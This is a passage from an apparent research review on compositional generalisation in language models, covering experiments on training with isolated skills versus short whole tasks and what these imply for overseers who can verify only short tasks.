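The best counter-evidence comes from Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on at most 500 worked solutions for each of three simple tasks: finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplying a letter's numeric computer code. They then tested the model on problems that combined two tasks it had only seen separately.

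When trained on ordinary worked solutions, the model usually produced the reasoning for one task and left out the other. The researchers suspected that it had never learned to continue after a finished piece of reasoning. To teach this, they changed some examples by putting random letters before the worked solution, inside tags marking them as an earlier step. The model got used to starting a solution after other text.

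At test time, a program added a tag to start the first piece of reasoning, let the model write, and then added another tag to start the next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the first two rows, the researchers trained one model on both tasks. For the last two, they trained a separate model for each task and merged the models by combining the changes to their parameters.

| Training on parts | Next letter and multiplication | Joining and next letter | Joining and multiplication |
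|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary format | 3.6 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
| One model, new format | 96.3 | 63.3 | 74.3 |
| Merged models, ordinary format | 70.4 | 54.8 | 77.0 |
| Merged models, new format | 95.4 | 19.2 | 75.4 |

The score rose from 3.6% to 96.3% without any examples of a combined task. This shows that the model already had the necessary skills, and almost all it had left to learn was to continue from one to the next. Merging raised the score to 70.4% even with the ordinary format, so the low score reflects one training method more than a limit on what a model can learn from parts.

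The new format made almost no difference for a single model on the other two pairs, and it made one of the merged models much worse. But 60% to 77% is already substantial transfer from parts alone. Llama 2-7B, an older model of similar size, never got more than 20% of any pair right with either format, so transfer also depends on what a model has learned before the experiment.

The program gave the model some help, because the researchers assumed that the number of parts was known and used tags to signal when to start each one. The method therefore mixes unaided transfer with outside assembly. The model still had to choose the next skill and find the right input for it. A program that kept the full dependency graph would have done both.

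Yin, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a limited number of whole tasks with only their final answers. This copy got 31.9% right on joining and next letter, and 2.0% on joining and multiplication. Training on parts with worked steps was clearly better than training on whole tasks with only final answers. Only the parts came with worked steps, so this isn't a fair test of parts against wholes, but it matches a situation supervisors may face, where they know the answers to a few whole tasks and have worked solutions only for the parts.

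A theoretical result explains when parts should suffice. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that learns single steps and then applies them repeatedly, always choosing the most likely next piece of text. They prove a bound of the form

error on the whole task ≤ constant × k × (sum of the errors on the steps)

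Here k is the length of each step in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The constant doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows as steps are added. If the situations in training differ from those in the whole task, the bound gains an extra term for every step, much as the coverage factor suggests.

Each of Liang and colleagues' training examples pairs a partly finished solution with the next step, so the model practises continuing from the middle of a problem. Yuan and colleagues' single-function problems are complete questions with their own final answers, so each one teaches the model to stop after one function. Supervisors who divide a task into parts can choose either kind of example. Training on partly finished solutions probably transfers better, but it requires someone to know what a half-finished solution looks like.

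Liang and colleagues' experiments support the theory. Models trained on short, written-out chains could solve longer and unfamiliar ones, while models trained without the intermediate steps could not. Writing out the current state at each step was crucial.

### Differences between the experiments

The designs differ in ways that affect how much each result can prove.

| Experiment | Models | Did a copy train on wholes? | What the copies had in equal amounts | Scoring |
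|---|---|---|---|---|
| String functions (Yuan and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Problems | Final answer, with mistakes sorted by type |
| Data structures (He and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Training steps | Final answer |
| Mathematics (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | No | – | Final answer |
| Robots (Wu, Wei and colleagues) | Five robot policies | No | – | Full success and partial progress |
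| Letters and multiplication (Yin, Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 2-7B | Yes, on answers without steps | Not matched | Final answer |

Giving both copies the same number of problems or training steps favours the one that trains on whole tasks, because each whole task contains several part tasks. In the data-structure experiment, each copy made about 19,200 attempts (30 steps, 128 problems per step, 5 attempts per problem). The copy trained on parts therefore practised about 19,200 operations, while the copy trained on wholes, with 5 to 10 operations per problem, practised roughly 100,000 to 190,000 and trained on far more text.

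This could explain some of the gap on chains. It can't explain much of the gap on segment trees or string functions, where more practice on the parts could have helped only a little. The model was already nearly perfect on the parts of the segment tree tasks, and it was right 90% of the time on single string functions but still failed most pairs.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* matched its training sets more closely. It fine-tuned one copy of a model on separate skills and another on whole tasks, with the same number of examples and the same mix of reasoning steps. Both copies were then trained with RL on whole tasks from a reserved set of about 90,000. The copy fine-tuned on separate skills did better at every amount of fine-tuning data. This suggests that training on separate skills can prepare a model better than training on whole tasks, provided that RL on whole tasks follows.

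Scoring only the final answer hides some progress. A model that improves from 80% to 85% on each operation still fails more than 99% of problems with 30 operations. The copies trained on parts may therefore have learned more about long problems than their scores show. He and colleagues considered scoring the intermediate states as well, but in early trials the models got fewer final answers right when they had to report those states in a fixed format.

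The starting model also matters. Yuan and colleagues' Llama model already solved about 5% of triples before RL, so RL on pairs had some successes to reinforce. The researchers discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts failed, so a model that could never combine two functions would have gained nothing from the same training. A model that already combines skills reliably may need to learn only the parts it lacks.

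That possibility makes model size the largest gap in this evidence. The language models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would respond to the same training. *Composition-RL* offers a partial comparison. Training on chained pairs of mathematics problems, instead of ordinary ones, helped its 30-billion-parameter model a lot, though less than it helped its 4-billion-parameter model. However, an ordinary mathematics problem already takes several steps, so even the models trained only on ordinary problems had practised combining smaller parts.

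## How much practice on whole tasks is needed, and of what kind

Whole tasks are hard for an overseer to check, so it matters how many of them a model needs in training and whether short ones are enough.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* compared practice on single string functions with practice on problems that combine them. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters) on worked solutions to three-step problems. They then gave copies of this model 300 steps of RL with an outcome reward, either on single functions or on three-step problems. On four-step combinations that appeared nowhere in training, accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after RL on single functions and 42.6% after RL on three-step problems.

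Both copies had already seen three-step solutions during fine-tuning, so 14.8% is not what training on parts alone would achieve. The copy that practised three-step problems also applied about three times as many functions in the same number of RL steps. But this probably explains little of the gap, because RL on combinations and RL on single functions led to similar accuracy on single functions. Compared with fine-tuning alone, RL on three-step problems raised accuracy on single functions by about 44 points, even though no training problem had presented a function by itself.

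### Removing a skill and putting it back

The same researchers tested whether a model that regularly combines some functions can also combine others. They removed 8 of the 24 functions from the RL problems, along with every combination that used one of them, but fine-tuning still covered all 24. Accuracy on problems that needed the removed functions fell at every length from one to four steps.

Putting the eight functions back as single-function problems restored only part of the lost accuracy and helped little on longer combinations, while putting them back inside combinations restored much more. These differences persisted when RL was extended to 1,000 steps. Adding the single-function problems to fine-tuning instead of RL made almost no difference.

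In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, practice combining some functions carried over to functions the model had never combined. The ability to combine functions therefore seems partly general, but a model uses a particular function more reliably if it has practised that function in combinations.

The researchers found much the same for what they call routing mechanisms, the rules that determine which earlier results a step receives. For example, a third step might receive only the first step's output, or the outputs of the first two steps joined together. In the notation of He and colleagues, routing belongs to ψ. Removing one of ten routing mechanisms from RL lowered accuracy on new combinations that needed it, and putting it back inside shorter combinations largely restored accuracy. Shorter combinations worked better than longer ones, and they are also easier for overseers to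 check.

The choice of combinations at each stage of training also matters. The model did best on new combinations when fine-tuning and RL had no combinations in common, and worst when fine-tuning had already included every combination used in RL. The overlap made almost no difference on familiar combinations. RL problems seem to be most useful when they require something the model hasn't already been shown how to do.

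The functions themselves should still appear in fine-tuning. Leaving four of them out of fine-tuning while keeping all of them in RL lowered final accuracy from 67% to 52% on new pairs and from 55% to 36% on new triples.

### The local-witness condition

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also gives a mathematical condition under which familiar pieces fit together in a new task. It treats a solution as a set of small choices, such as which skill to apply and which earlier result to use. Let v be some choices that meet at one point in a solution, and let u be the choice that has to fit all of them. W(v) is the set of choices that occurred together with v somewhere in training. The *local-witness condition* is

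u ∈ W(v) for every u and v that meet in the new task

Training must have included every interface in the new task, though not necessarily in the same problem. The proof goes through the solution one layer at a time. At each layer, the required choices have already occurred together in training, so a model that has learned which choices fit together never has to make an unfamiliar combination.

Suppose that training on the string functions includes f(g(x)) and g(r(x)), where g deletes vowels, f shrinks runs of a letter and r reverses the string. The new task is f(g(r("banana"))). Reversing gives "ananab", deleting the vowels gives "nnb", and shrinking the run gives "nb". Training never included this three-step problem, but it did include passing a reversed string to g and a string without vowels to f, so the condition holds. It doesn't hold for g(f(x)), which uses two of the same functions,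 because training never passed the output of f to g.

The condition requires more when a task merges branches. Suppose the new task interlaces g(x), a string without vowels, with r(x), a reversed string. Training must then include an example in which the interlacing function received a string without vowels in its first slot and a reversed string in its second. Separate examples that pair each of these with some other kind of string aren't enough.

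If the condition holds, training can cover far fewer cases than there are whole tasks. With 24 functions there are about 63 trillion chains of ten steps, but every interface in those chains is one of only 576 ordered pairs of functions. Merges add more interfaces. If any of the 24 functions could receive the outputs of any two others, there would be 13,824 interfaces to cover.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may also succeed at an interface it has never seen. For example, Yuan and colleagues' model solved 64% of pairs made from functions it had never combined. It may have treated "pass this string to the next function" as one interface, whatever the functions were. If so, it needed far fewer than 576 examples. The theorem doesn't determine how finely a particular model divides its interfaces.

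The condition also counts an interface as covered after one appearance, assuming the model has learned from that appearance. The coverage factor of He and colleagues is stricter because it also depends on how rare the interface is in training.

### Does RL need combined examples to start from?

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on single functions, and RL then taught it to combine them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that RL could not teach a model to combine skills unless the fine-tuning data included some combined examples.

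The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters) and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10. The numbers had made-up names so that the model couldn't rely on sums it had memorised. Given a list of operations, the model had to find either the result from the starting number or the starting number from the result.

A combined problem links several of these. For example, part 1 is to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, and part 2 is to find the number that gives 1 when added to the answer to part 1. The answers are 1 and 0.

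One version of the model was fine-tuned on such two-part problems and on ordinary problems of two to five operations. Another was fine-tuned only on the ordinary problems. Both were then trained with RL on chains of three to five parts. RL greatly improved the version fine-tuned on two-part problems but did not improve the other, even though the other could solve the individual parts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues. The experiments differ in at least four ways:

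| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| How a problem shows that parts combine | Nested calls, as in program code | Numbered parts that refer to earlier answers |
| Shortest combined problem in RL | Two functions | Three parts |
| Number of RL problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |

The shortest combined problem may matter most, because RL can only reinforce something that the model already does occasionally. A formula in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* makes this precise. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model makes some useful move, such as passing the first answer to the second part. Let Δ be the success rate of those attempts minus the success rate of the others. The strength with which RL pushes the model towards the move is proportional to

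p × (1 − p) × Δ

If the success rate p is zero, there is no push. A very small p is almost as bad in practice, because every attempt at a problem may fail. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each problem, it solves about 56% of problems at least once. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time and makes 8 attempts, it solves fewer than 1% of them.

The Llama model already solved about 5% of triples before RL, and its RL problems included pairs, which are easier. The Qwen model without combined examples had to start with chains of at least three parts. It had practised carrying a running total through several operations, but not using the answer to one problem as a number in another. These differences probably explain the conflict, but the model, the notation and the amount of training also differed. Giving the same Qwen model RL on two-part problems would be a more direct test,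 but Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not run it.

Pretraining makes the comparison even harder. Llama was pretrained on a great deal of text and code before fine-tuning on the string functions, and code is full of nested calls. A model fine-tuned only on individual functions may therefore have already trained on many examples that combined functions.

### Chains in pretraining

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small Transformer of roughly 40 million parameters from scratch. Its only task was to rewrite strings by fixed rules. If a rule turns b into dff, the model may expand b to dff or contract dff to b.

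The pretraining data consisted of random sequences of these moves. In RL, the model had to contract a long string to a single target symbol in an answer of at most 256 tokens. Many problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit.

RL taught the model to combine moves. For example, it learned to go straight from bae to a, given that ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts.

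Whether combined moves appeared depended on how the moves were arranged in pretraining. They never appeared reliably when there were few contractions in a row, and they appeared earlier and more often when there were more. In a control run, Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the total number of contractions about the same as in a successful run but scattered them, so that one followed another less often. The control model largely failed to develop combined moves.

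The pretraining sequences were made of random moves, each starting from the result of the previous one, and didn't solve any problem. This could be useful for oversight, because people can check such a sequence without knowing the answer to a hard problem, just by confirming that each step is valid and starts from the right input. However, the evidence comes from a very small model and a toy language, and the model still needed RL with a reward for correct final answers.

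Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect of RL when they trained Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) to simplify logic circuits. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that removed one gate at a time. After RL, it combined several removals and solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the one-gate method, with 16 attempts at each. Before RL, it rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the RL-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that was never demonstrated or required in training. These results support the optimistic side of the dispute, but the model could already remove gates one after another before RL, so it had not learned the removals only in isolation.

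The string-rewriting experiment also helps explain why Yuan and colleagues got poor results from fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. When Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned their model this way, it learned many more invalid shortcuts than it did under RL. A solution can reach the correct final answer through an invalid step, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the entire solution, including any invalid steps.

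### When fifty examples are enough

The smallest amount of whole-task practice that worked was in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. The researchers taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, facts about invented people. One skill was answering questions from facts learned in training, and another was answering from facts in an accompanying text. A whole task requires both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might have to find the editor in the text, then recall the partner and their occupation from training.

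After fine-tuning on the two skills separately, the model correctly answered 24% to 35% of combined questions, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Adding just 50 combined examples, through either RL or more fine-tuning, raised its accuracy significantly. With 12,800 combined examples, it roughly matched a model fine-tuned on all 181,000. But when the model had learned only one of the skills, RL on combined questions did not help it much with new kinds of question.

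Fine-tuning only on whole tasks encouraged memorisation. The model trained on all 181,000 combined questions got 90% right when the sequence of relationships, such as chief editor, business partner, occupation, had appeared in training. It got 76% right on new sequences of familiar relationships, but only 18% when a sequence included a relationship not covered by any training question. The model trained on separate skills got 24% right on this last group without training on any combined examples.

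In the biography experiment, each question used to train the separate skills already linked two to five facts, all from memory or all from the text. The model had practised linking facts and mainly had to learn to switch between memory and text. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, where fine-tuning on two- and three-step solutions worked better than fine-tuning on single functions.

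The change in the model's mistakes fits this explanation. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RL, its first mistake moved from about 18% of the way through the solution to about 72%. Before RL, most first mistakes were in using facts from the text, but afterwards most were failures to recall a fact. Fifty examples may therefore be enough to add one missing interface, but this is little evidence of how many a model that has practised only isolated steps would need.

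### From pairs to triples

If models learn interfaces, practice on pairs should help with triples that join their parts in the same way. *Composition-RL* tested this on ordinary mathematics problems. To make a pair, it names the answer to one problem X, replaces a number in another problem with Y, and connects the two with a sentence such as "Y is 6 less than X". A triple uses two such links.

The table shows accuracy on triples, in per cent, for Qwen3 models trained by RL on either single problems or pairs.

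| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 | 29.1 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 | 27.3 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 | 10.3 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 | 19.9 |

All four models improved without any practice on triples. The two larger models gained less, but they also had less room to improve. Since single problems also take several steps, the gains mainly reflect practice with this particular link.

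The researchers also checked whether the link itself caused the benefit. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on several sets of 12,000 problems and compared its average accuracy on six standard tests, none of which used linked problems.

| Training problems | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single problems | 28.1 |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8 |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0 |
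| Linked pairs | 30.3 |
| Linked triples | 29.8 |

Training on pairs of problems helped only when the model had to find the first answer itself and use it, not when that answer was supplied. Training schemes in which the supervisor always provides the finished input may therefore lose this benefit. The differences are only a few points, but they are in the direction we would expect if practice at carrying a result from one problem to the next matters.

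Linked pairs also made the outcome reward more informative. The model reached the right final answer after getting the first problem wrong in only 0.43% of the attempts that the researchers analysed. An overseer who marked only the final answers would therefore indirectly check almost all the first answers too. Short whole tasks with many wrong routes to the right answer, such as yes-or-no questions, wouldn't have this advantage.

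### How hard the practice problems should be

Starting training with triples of problems was no better than starting with pairs, but increasing the number gradually worked better. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.4% on the standard tests after training on single problems and then pairs, and 36.4% after a further stage of triples. These runs used more training, so the improvement doesn't come from the order alone.

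Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a stronger effect of difficulty in their arithmetic experiment. They taught one model to find an unknown starting number by working backwards from the result, using problems with two to five operations. On problems with six to nine operations, it scored 38.9% before RL. RL on more problems with two to five operations lowered this to 25.6%, while RL on problems with six to nine raised it to 96.0%. The model already solved nearly all the short problems, so RL on them gave it little to learn from.

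Short whole tasks are therefore useful for RL only while the model still fails some of them. An overseer could use the shortest tasks for fine-tuning and save for RL the longest ones that people can still check. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on four-step problems after fine-tuning and RL on three-step problems, so the RL problems don't always have to be longer than the fine-tuning problems. But that model still had plenty to learn about three-step problems when RL began.

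The gain from RL also depended on which methods the model had seen in fine-tuning. Working backwards suits problems that ask for the starting number, and working forwards suits those that ask for the result. A model that had seen both methods learned during RL to pick the right one, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47% to about 96%. Models that had seen only one method stayed below 60%, because they didn't discover the other during RL.

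### Combinations that models learn late

Two whole tasks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with a version of Countdown that requires the player to use every number exactly once. They trained Qwen2.5 models with RL on puzzles of three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each test puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

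They also looked at the shape of each solution. A *balanced* solution to a four-number puzzle combines two pairs, as in (A + B) ÷ (C − D). A *left-heavy* one has its complicated part first, and a *right-heavy* one has it last, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The table shows what percentage of the model's solutions of each shape were correct, counting only those whose final operation is division.

| Shape | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
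|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Left-heavy | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Right-heavy | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Balanced solutions have fewer layers of nesting, which helps explain why models learn them first. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions have the same number of layers, but Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy ones are harder because a model writes from left to right and has to commit to "A ÷" before writing the complicated part that follows. The gap between the two is large for the smallest model but only three points for the largest. For subtraction, the largest model was even slightly better on right-heavy solutions, so this difficulty may fade as models improve.

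The models could also produce expressions with shapes they had never practised. Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle based on A ÷ B + C, including the four-number versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve such puzzles, first with three numbers and later with four. It could write expressions of this shape before RL but rarely used them for the right puzzle, so RL mostly taught it when to use them.

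Formal mathematics offers weaker evidence of the same preference. Park and colleagues examined proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B that split into two subproofs. After RL, 29% of the model's proofs were right-heavy, compared with 35% of the proofs used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning proofs are only a proxy for what the model would have written before RL, so something other than RL may explain the difference.

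An overseer who chooses short whole tasks at random could therefore misjudge the model's ability. If most of the tasks have a balanced shape, a model may do well on them but remain unreliable on shapes that longer tasks often require. It would be safer to choose some practice tasks for their shape, particularly ones where the model has to commit to a plan before working out the hardest part.

### Short tasks that people can check

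Together, these experiments suggest a way to train on whole tasks without judging the largest ones. A person can check a review of two studies on iron supplements, even if nobody has time to check a review of forty. Even the small review requires the model to turn a judgment about each study's bias into a weight for that study, then turn the weights into a conclusion. If the large review only repeats these steps, practice on small reviews could teach the model to do large ones.

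However, some interfaces may appear only in the large review. Several of the forty studies may report on the same patients, or the studies together may show that researchers tend not to publish negative results. An overseer could build a small review around two studies with the same patients, but only if they already knew that this problem occurs. A pattern of missing results would be hard to reproduce with only two studies.

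Ordinary mistakes can still accumulate when a model is familiar with the interfaces between steps. The Llama model trained on three-step problems still failed more than half of the new four-step ones. Training on short whole tasks can teach a model how to connect the parts, but long tasks may also need voting or an outside program to keep errors down.

In most of these experiments, a program generated the problems, so the researchers could list the functions and the ways of joining them in advance. The overseer of a security review has no such list, but could build one with a method similar to DAgger: let the model attempt long reviews, record the places where it passes a result from one step to another, and turn the unfamiliar ones into short tasks for people to check.

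## What neural networks learn from parts instead of the rule for combining them

A model trained only on f and g separately must rely on its inductive bias when given f(g(x)). *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a model's behavior on new kinds of input depends on such biases rather than on how well it fits its training data.

Many researchers think that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. This bias favours learning to combine parts only when that is the simplest way to fit the data. Memorising how every pair and triple of string functions behaves would take a lot of capacity, while learning to pass a string from one function to the next takes comparatively little. But if training includes only single functions, a solution that ignores composition is at least as simple as one that handles it, and it fits every training example.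 The worst failures should therefore involve parts that the model has only seen alone. Experiments with simple commands found this pattern years before the RL experiments on string functions.

### A verb that appeared only by itself

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simple English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks with one or two layers of at most 400 units each. These networks read a command one word at a time. The table shows the best network's accuracy on each kind of command they kept out of training.

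| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2 |

In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" by itself, repeated until it made up about a tenth of the examples, along with every command for verbs such as "walk" and "run". The network had learned what "jump" meant and what "twice" did to other verbs, but it almost never carried out a command that combined the two.

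The network did better with "turn left" because that command's action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands. "Walk left", for example, means LTURN WALK, so the network had often produced LTURN alongside other actions. It had produced JUMP only as a complete answer.

The network's internal representation of "jump" was also isolated from those of other commands. On a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its closest match scored only 0.15. The network seems to have stored the verb as a special case, so nothing it had learned about "twice" from the other verbs applied to "jump".

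Training on a few combinations made a large difference. With 8 different combined "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, with 16 to 77.8%, and with 32 to 88.4%. But a high score didn't mean the network had learned the rule. One network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Repeating a new word in one sentence did little to help a neural network translate variations of that sentence. Lake and Baroni trained a small English–French translation network on data that included 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective. They then tested it on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

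In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalization it was meant to measure. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, recovering the command from the actions. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, although their mistakes still followed no clear rule.

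### New words in old structures, and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used a test closer to everyday English. Networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. Those with about 10 million parameters got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of sentences that combined familiar elements in new ways.

COGS tests two kinds of novelty. In some test sentences, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but in a position it never held in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. In other test sentences, the structure itself is new. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only after the verb in training but before it in the test. Accuracy was zero or close to it on new structures and higher on new placements of words.

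Raising the number of examples that introduce each word from one to 100 improved accuracy on new placements but not on new structures. Making the Transformer five times larger helped with neither. These results are evidence against trying to fix poor combination with more practice on the parts. Some of the failure may come from the test's notation, though, since *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect the scores.

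*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure how new a test's combinations are. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query. A program generated every question from a small set of rules, called atoms. The ways in which questions combine those rules are called compounds. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test asks "Who produced Inception?", which combines atoms from the training questions into a new compound.

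If p is a compound's share of the training data and q is its share of the test data, their measure is

compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

The divergence is 0 when the training and test sets contain the same compounds in the same proportions, and 1 when they share none. Because the exponent on p is small, the divergence depends mostly on whether training includes a compound at all. Suppose one compound makes up 99% of the test set and a second makes up the other 1%. If training contains only the second compound, the divergence is 0.98. If training instead contains 1% of the first compound and 99% of the second, the divergence drops to 0.36.

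Keysers and colleagues then split the questions so that atoms were almost equally common in training and test but compounds differed as much as possible, with a divergence of about 0.7. Three types of network failed on these splits, and accuracy was strongly negatively correlated with divergence. Unfamiliar atoms can't explain this, because the atoms were just as familiar in the easy splits as in the hard ones. A follow-up, *-CFQ* (2020), found that new compounds remained difficult at every training set size, although more data continued to help.

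### What later solved such tests

A language model can solve SCAN if its prompt shows it how to break a command down. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used 8 examples of splitting a long command into short ones and 14 examples of turning commands into actions. In an example from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It answers them in that order, and each answer joins the prompt for the next.

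*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, scored 16.7% on a SCAN test of new combinations when given an ordinary prompt. Least-to-most prompting, which explicitly splits a problem into subproblems, raised this to 99.7%. Showing intermediate steps without the splitting gave only 16%, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

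But people supplied the method for splitting each problem, and 8 examples were enough only because SCAN's grammar has just 20 rules. The method is close to outside assembly, since the model no longer has to work out from the parts how they fit together. Errors also still add up. Accuracy at joining the last letters of a list of words fell from 94% for 4 words to 74% for 12.

Another solution is to train the inductive bias itself. Lake and Baroni had suggested exposing a network to many environments with similar rules, and they tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a small Transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages. Each came with a few example commands, and the network had to carry out new ones. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and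 had to learn how to work out a word's meaning and use it in combinations. It nearly solved tests like "jump", but failed when commands needed longer outputs than in training or when sentences had new structures. The method relies on practice with combinations in almost every invented language, so it doesn't show that isolated parts are enough.

### What scale needs

Larger networks and more data can be enough without a special prompt or curriculum. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained multilayer perceptrons, the plainest type of neural network, on tasks built by adding modules together:

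output = Ω × ReLU(Σ zₖ × Θₖ × x)

Each module is a matrix of numbers Θₖ, and zₖ sets how strongly it contributes to the task. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of which modules to use. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs for combinations left out of training. The networks ranged from roughly 100,000 to tens of millions of parameters, and larger ones did consistently better given enough data. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

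Redhardt and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. So as the number of tasks grows, the general solution becomes much simpler than memorisation. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

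The training data had to include every module, and no module could be rare, but a few very common modules did no harm. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorise a module it sees only a handful of times, which is probably also what happened with "jump".

The combinations also had to connect all the modules. A simpler task, adding two hidden values, shows why. Suppose training pairs a₁ and a₂ only with b₁ and b₂, and pairs a₃ and a₄ only with b₃ and b₄. A network could overestimate a₁ and a₂ by 10 and underestimate b₁ and b₂ by 10, and every sum in training would still be right. But its answer for a₁ + b₃ would be 10 too high. More examples of the same pairs would not correct this, but one example of a₁ + b₃ would.

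Training on isolated parts violates this condition completely, because no part ever occurs with another. The result therefore supports training on varied short whole tasks more than training on parts. Redhardt and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the full list of modules behind most real data, so it is hard to tell whether a training set meets the conditions.

Larger networks do not always perform better. In *COGITAO* (2025), increasing Transformers from 1 million to 25 million parameters did not significantly improve their performance on visual puzzles that require new combinations of transformations. These networks were still small, and each trained on 100,000 examples, so they may have lacked data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that generalization in vision models depended on the variety of combinations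 in the training data rather than the amount of data alone.

### Where pattern matching ends

A common explanation of these failures is that networks match patterns from training instead of applying rules. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) made this case with multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time when given no examples. Versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on multiplication did very well on numbers of the sizes in their training data but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues argued that the models succeeded when a problem contained pieces of calculation they had already seen. Those scores are long out of date. The explanation was influential, but it was too vague to test precisely.

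Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, turned it into a definition. Their basic task takes three symbols and combines them in two steps:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Both functions are random tables, and the network sees only the three symbols and the final answer. Suppose training shows that A B E and C D E have the same answer, which is some evidence that A B and C D are interchangeable. If training also includes A B F, the network can give the same answer for C D F, which it has never seen. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalizing through such substitutions. A network that generalizes only this way can solve only the problems it can reach from a training example through a chain of supported substitutions.

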